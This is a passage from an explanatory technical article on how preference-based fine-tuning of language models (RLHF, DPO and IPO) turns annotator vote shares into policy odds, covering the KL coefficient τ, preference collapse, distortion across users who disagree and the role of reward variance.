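The table shows the result when the starting model is equally likely to produce either response.

| Share of people who prefer A | Policy's odds for A, τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1.04 to 1 | 1.08 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
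| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 2.25 to 1 | 58 to 1 |
| 70% | 2.3 to 1 | 5.4 to 1 | 4,800 to 1 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 81 to 1 | 3.5 billion to 1 |

With τ = 1, the policy reproduces the human odds. With τ = 0.1, as in the animal experiment, it raises them to the tenth power, so a 61% majority makes the policy choose the popular response 99% of the time.

The exaggeration follows from the training objective, which is to get a high average score, not to match the shares of votes. If 60% of annotators picked the correct answer to an arithmetic question, a developer would want the policy to give that answer nearly every time, but if 60% preferred tea to coffee, the developer might want the policy to keep suggesting both.

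A small τ also magnifies the sensitivity that Xu and Kankanhalli describe. In the ocean example, 67% of people should prefer "Dolphin and shark" (A) to "Shark and whale" (B), so with τ = 0.1 the policy favors A over B by about 1,100 to 1. But if the reward model learns that 98.01% of people, instead of 99%, prefer A to the spreadsheet error (C), the policy is split almost evenly between A and B.

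### Unanimous labels make the KL penalty irrelevant

If everyone prefers A to B, the score gap between them is infinite, and it stays infinite when divided by τ, the weight of the KL penalty. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues conclude that the ideal policy never produces B, however strong the penalty. The same happens when the labels are unanimous only because few people voted.

They demonstrated the problem by running DPO on three responses, where the first beat both others and the second beat the third. After 18,000 training steps the policy produced almost nothing but the first response, at every value of τ they tried. In another example one response never won, and DPO drove its probability to zero at every τ. (The dataset printed for that example contains no comparison with the losing response, presumably because a pair is missing.)

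Ordinary RLHF may have some protection because developers don't fit the reward model perfectly. They stop training or regularise the model while the reward gaps are still finite, and τ can limit the effect of a finite gap. A gap of 5 gives odds of 148 to 1 with τ = 1, but only 1.6 to 1 with τ = 10. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit, a point *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* repeats.

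This protection has been argued for but not measured, since the experiments compared DPO only with a new method. It also weakens if the developer trains the reward model for longer, because the score gaps keep growing. DPO training can also stop early. At any given implicit score gap, a policy trained with a larger τ has moved less from its starting model, so this KL setting matters in practice even though it drops out of the ideal solution.

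### A finite target for every pair

The new method was identity preference optimisation (IPO). Instead of log-odds, it maximises the policy's average win rate against the responses in the data, minus the usual KL penalty. A win rate can't exceed 1, so no response can gain an unlimited advantage. The loss for each labelled pair is, up to a constant factor,

(h − 1/(2τ))²

Here h is the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of the chosen response over the rejected one. With τ = 0.1, the target for h is 5, and the loss pushes h back down if it rises above that.

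When the reference policy is equally likely to produce either of two responses and annotators always prefer the same one, IPO's optimal policy produces the preferred response 51% of the time with τ = 10, 62% with τ = 1 and 99.3% with τ = 0.1. DPO's optimal policy produces it 100% of the time at all three values of τ.

When annotators disagree about a pair, their targets partly cancel, and h settles at (2p − 1)/(2τ). The table compares the resulting odds when τ = 0.1, starting from even odds.

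| Share of people who prefer A | RLHF or DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 90% | 3.5 billion to 1 | 55 to 1 |
| 99% | 9 × 10¹⁹ to 1 | 134 to 1 |
| 100% | No limit | 148 to 1 |

The two methods apply τ to different quantities, so a developer could make IPO's odds much larger by lowering τ further. The more important difference is that under IPO, going from 99% support to unanimity barely changes the policy.

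In the ocean example, IPO removes nearly all the sensitivity, but it also removes nearly all the evidence that A is better. With the original votes and τ = 0.1, IPO raises the log-odds of A over C by 4.9 and of B over C by 4.8, so a policy that starts with even odds ends up favouring A over B by only 52.5% to 47.5%. If the share of votes for A over C were 98.01% or 99.99%, the policy would favour A over B 50% or 55% of the time, respectively. This is an unusually clear example of the trade-off that Xu and Kankanhalli proposed.

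One of the paper's examples is less convincing. Of its four responses, the fourth beats each of the others 75% of the time. The first beats the second 99% of the time but usually loses to the other two. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues report that with τ = 0.1, DPO favours the first response because of its one lopsided win, while IPO favours the fourth. But a fitted Bradley-Terry model must predict the correct total number of wins for each response. If the data sample all pairs equally often, the fourth response wins most and must get the highest score, so fully trained DPO should favour it too.

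### What IPO leaves unsolved

*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) argues that IPO amplifies weak preferences and dampens strong ones because it sets the same target for every pair. Disagreement among annotators can lower the effective target, as the table shows, but only if the data contain several votes on the pair or on similar ones. If each pair has only one vote, a pair that differs by a spelling correction gets the same target as one that differs by a correction to dangerous medical advice.

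Another criticism of both IPO and DPO is that their losses depend only on the ratio between the two responses' probabilities (Jiang, Huang and Wei, 2023, *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*). Dividing both probabilities by 100 leaves the loss unchanged, even though it moves the policy far from its starting model and shifts the remaining probability to responses that nobody compared. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix. In their example, the data cover only two of three responses, so infinitely many policies minimise the IPO loss and the third response can have almost any probability. Jiang and colleagues propose adding a term that trains the policy on the original fine-tuning data.

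*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) trains several policies on separate parts of the data and favours responses on which the policies agree. This could catch a strong preference that rests on a single unusual label, but it would not limit a preference that appears in every part of the data.

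IPO's solution also depends on which responses the developer samples for comparison. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) considers cases where a majority prefers one response to every alternative. It proves that for any fixed sampling rule, there are such preferences for which IPO doesn't make that response the most likely.

A strong preference can cause this failure. Suppose X beats Y and Z with 51% of the votes each, while Y beats Z with 99%. If the data sample all three equally, Y's average win rate is 66% and X's is 51%, counting a response's comparison with itself as half a win. With τ = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, IPO makes Y 4.6 times as likely as X, although most people prefer X. Chen and colleagues proved that IPO keeps the right order if the preference between any two responses is at least as strong as the preference between each neighbouring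 pair in the ranking from one to the other. Bradley-Terry preferences meet this condition.

Sampling good responses more often can make the trained model favour one of them over another more strongly. In the ocean example, if annotators compare all three pairs and the three responses are sampled equally often, a model trained with IPO at τ = 0.1 favours A over B by 3.2 to 1. If A and B each make up 45% of the samples and the error makes up 10%, the odds rise to 4.6 to 1.

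Developers often collect new comparisons of the current policy's outputs, so the policy shapes its own training data. Chen and colleagues proved that, with aggressive updates, this training can collapse onto extreme policies when preferences form a consistent ranking and can oscillate when they form a cycle. They found similar behaviour in DPO and identified settings that guarantee convergence.

### When the starting model outvotes people

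Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term preference collapse for a policy that virtually ignores minority preferences. They show that this can happen even with a perfect reward model, and they trace it mainly to the starting model. With τ = 1, the trained policy's odds of giving one answer over another are the starting model's odds times the human odds. If 70% of people prefer tea but the starting model suggests coffee 99 times as often as tea, the trained policy still suggests coffee about 42 times as often. In this example the policy goes against even the majority, although no human preference is strong.

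A small τ is another cause. Xiao and colleagues note that with τ = 0.1, support above 70% leads to a probability above 99%.

Starting models often have such lopsided odds between individual texts. When Xiao and colleagues sampled two responses to the same prompt from Llama-2-7B, the model usually gave one a far higher probability than the other. They suggest that length may be responsible, since each extra token lowers the probability of the whole text. They measured perplexities of around 5.5, so a typical token divides the probability by about 5.5. At that rate, 13 extra tokens can offset odds of 3.5 billion to 1. But a policy can word the same suggestion in many ways, so the odds between two particular texts may differ greatly from the odds between suggesting tea and suggesting coffee.

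To remove the starting model's influence, Xiao and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with a term that rewards varied output. The ideal policy then reproduces the reward model's choice probabilities exactly. But when they trained a small model, OPT-1.3B, with this term, it produced nonsense, and its perplexity rose from about 7 to over 2,300. They therefore applied the new term only to text to which the starting model assigns a high enough probability, and kept the KL penalty elsewhere.

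With τ = 1, this version reduced the mismatch (KL divergence) between Llama-2-7B's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57. But the average response grew from 108 to 254 tokens, and entropy, a measure of variety, fell from 1.05 to 0.79, although the method was meant to preserve variety. The mismatch is also calculated from reward scores already divided by τ. A small τ exaggerates differences between those scores, so a policy could match them perfectly and still fail to reflect most minority preferences.

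### One score for people who disagree

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) consider users who want different things. Each user gets a benefit between 0 and 1 from each response and makes noisy choices according to a personal Bradley-Terry model, in which the score gap is β times the difference in benefit. A larger β makes each user's choices more predictable. (This β is not the KL penalty coefficient.) Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average benefit to the average benefit from the trained policy. A distortion of 5 means that users could get only a fifth of the best achievable average benefit.

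The table applies their formulas for training with unlimited data and no KL limit. The second column gives the strongest preference any one user can have.

| β | Strongest individual preference | Best possible guarantee | Upper bound for RLHF and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee less distortion than the values in the third column. This is because the logistic curve flattens, so someone who cares enormously has little more influence than someone who cares moderately. Suppose β = 10 and 4.8% of users get a benefit of 1 from response A and nothing from any other, while everyone else gets nothing from A and 0.01 from every other response. Votes on every pair then split evenly, even though some users have extreme preferences and A's average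 benefit is five times that of any other response.

A KL limit can make RLHF and DPO far worse, with distortion that grows exponentially in β. Like the ocean example, the proof uses two responses, A and B, that are almost always compared with a third, C, rather than with each other. Here C beats both overwhelmingly. Suppose β = 10 and nearly all users get a benefit of 1 from C, 0.1 from A and nothing from B, while two in 10,000 get a benefit of 1 from B alone. Because of that small minority, B beats C slightly more often than A does. If comparisons between A and B are rare enough, B gets the higher score, although A's average benefit is 500 times as large. The starting model almost never produces C, and the KL limit stops the policy from learning to, so the policy chooses between A and B and picks B.

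This case requires the compared responses to differ greatly from those the starting model produces. Gölz and colleagues don't know whether exponential distortion can occur when the two match. They prove that a method called Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee in every setting they study, with or without a KL limit. Nash learning looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in more than half of comparisons, so it doesn't reduce disagreement to one score per response.

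*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* proves that IPO finds the same kind of equilibrium if it continually compares responses from the current policy. Together, the two results imply that this online version of IPO has the same guarantee as Nash learning, if it reaches the equilibrium and the model that labels the comparisons is accurate.

### Why a policy needs clear score gaps

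Shrinking the gaps between scores can also do harm. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied reward variance, which measures how widely the scores spread across the responses a policy is likely to produce. If these responses all score about the same, the policy has little signal to learn from. They proved that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance to a thousandth raises this minimum time tenfold.

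The test used Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, and treated an existing reward model as the standard of true quality. One of the six reward models tested ranked every pair correctly, but the gaps between its scores had been artificially compressed. The policy improved more slowly with it than with less accurate models whose scores were more spread out. Across the six models, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true quality after one pass through the prompts. Accuracy on the policy's own responses had a correlation of −0.28, partly because of the compressed model. The average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94.

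Razin and colleagues first put all the reward models on a common scale, so the benefit came from how well each model separated likely responses relative to that scale. The results therefore don't imply that a developer should multiply the scores. Even a huge gap between a good answer and a spreadsheet error adds almost nothing if the policy never produces the error. The gaps also have to be right. In a second experiment, training with the highest-variance reward model raised that model's scores the most, but the model was inaccurate and did not produce the best policies. With longer training, true quality can fall as the policy exploits a reward model's errors.

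### Which failures come from strong preferences?

The table separates the causes by what would have to change for each failure to go away.

| Failure | Does it require strong preferences? | Does it come from the Bradley-Terry model? | Would a larger τ help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A modest majority becomes a near-certainty | No | Partly, since IPO exaggerates less at the same τ | Yes |
| Unanimous labels eliminate a response | Yes, or too few votes | Yes, because log-odds have no limit | Not in fully trained DPO, but yes with finite scores |
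| The starting model overrides people | No | No | No, it makes this worse |
| The policy serves a mixed population badly | Yes, in individuals | Partly, since any method loses some benefit | Not reliably |
| The policy learns slowly | No, small gaps cause it | No | No |

Only the elimination of responses under unanimous labels follows directly from strong preferences in the population, and even that depends on converting choice probabilities into log-odds. The distortion results concern strong preferences in individuals, which can cancel out in the votes. Several of the most extreme figures, including the 3.5 billion to 1, result more from τ than from the preference. Raising τ to 1 would restore the human odds of 9 to 1 in that case, but only if the starting model were neutral. Raising it further would pull the policy back towards whatever the starting model favoured.
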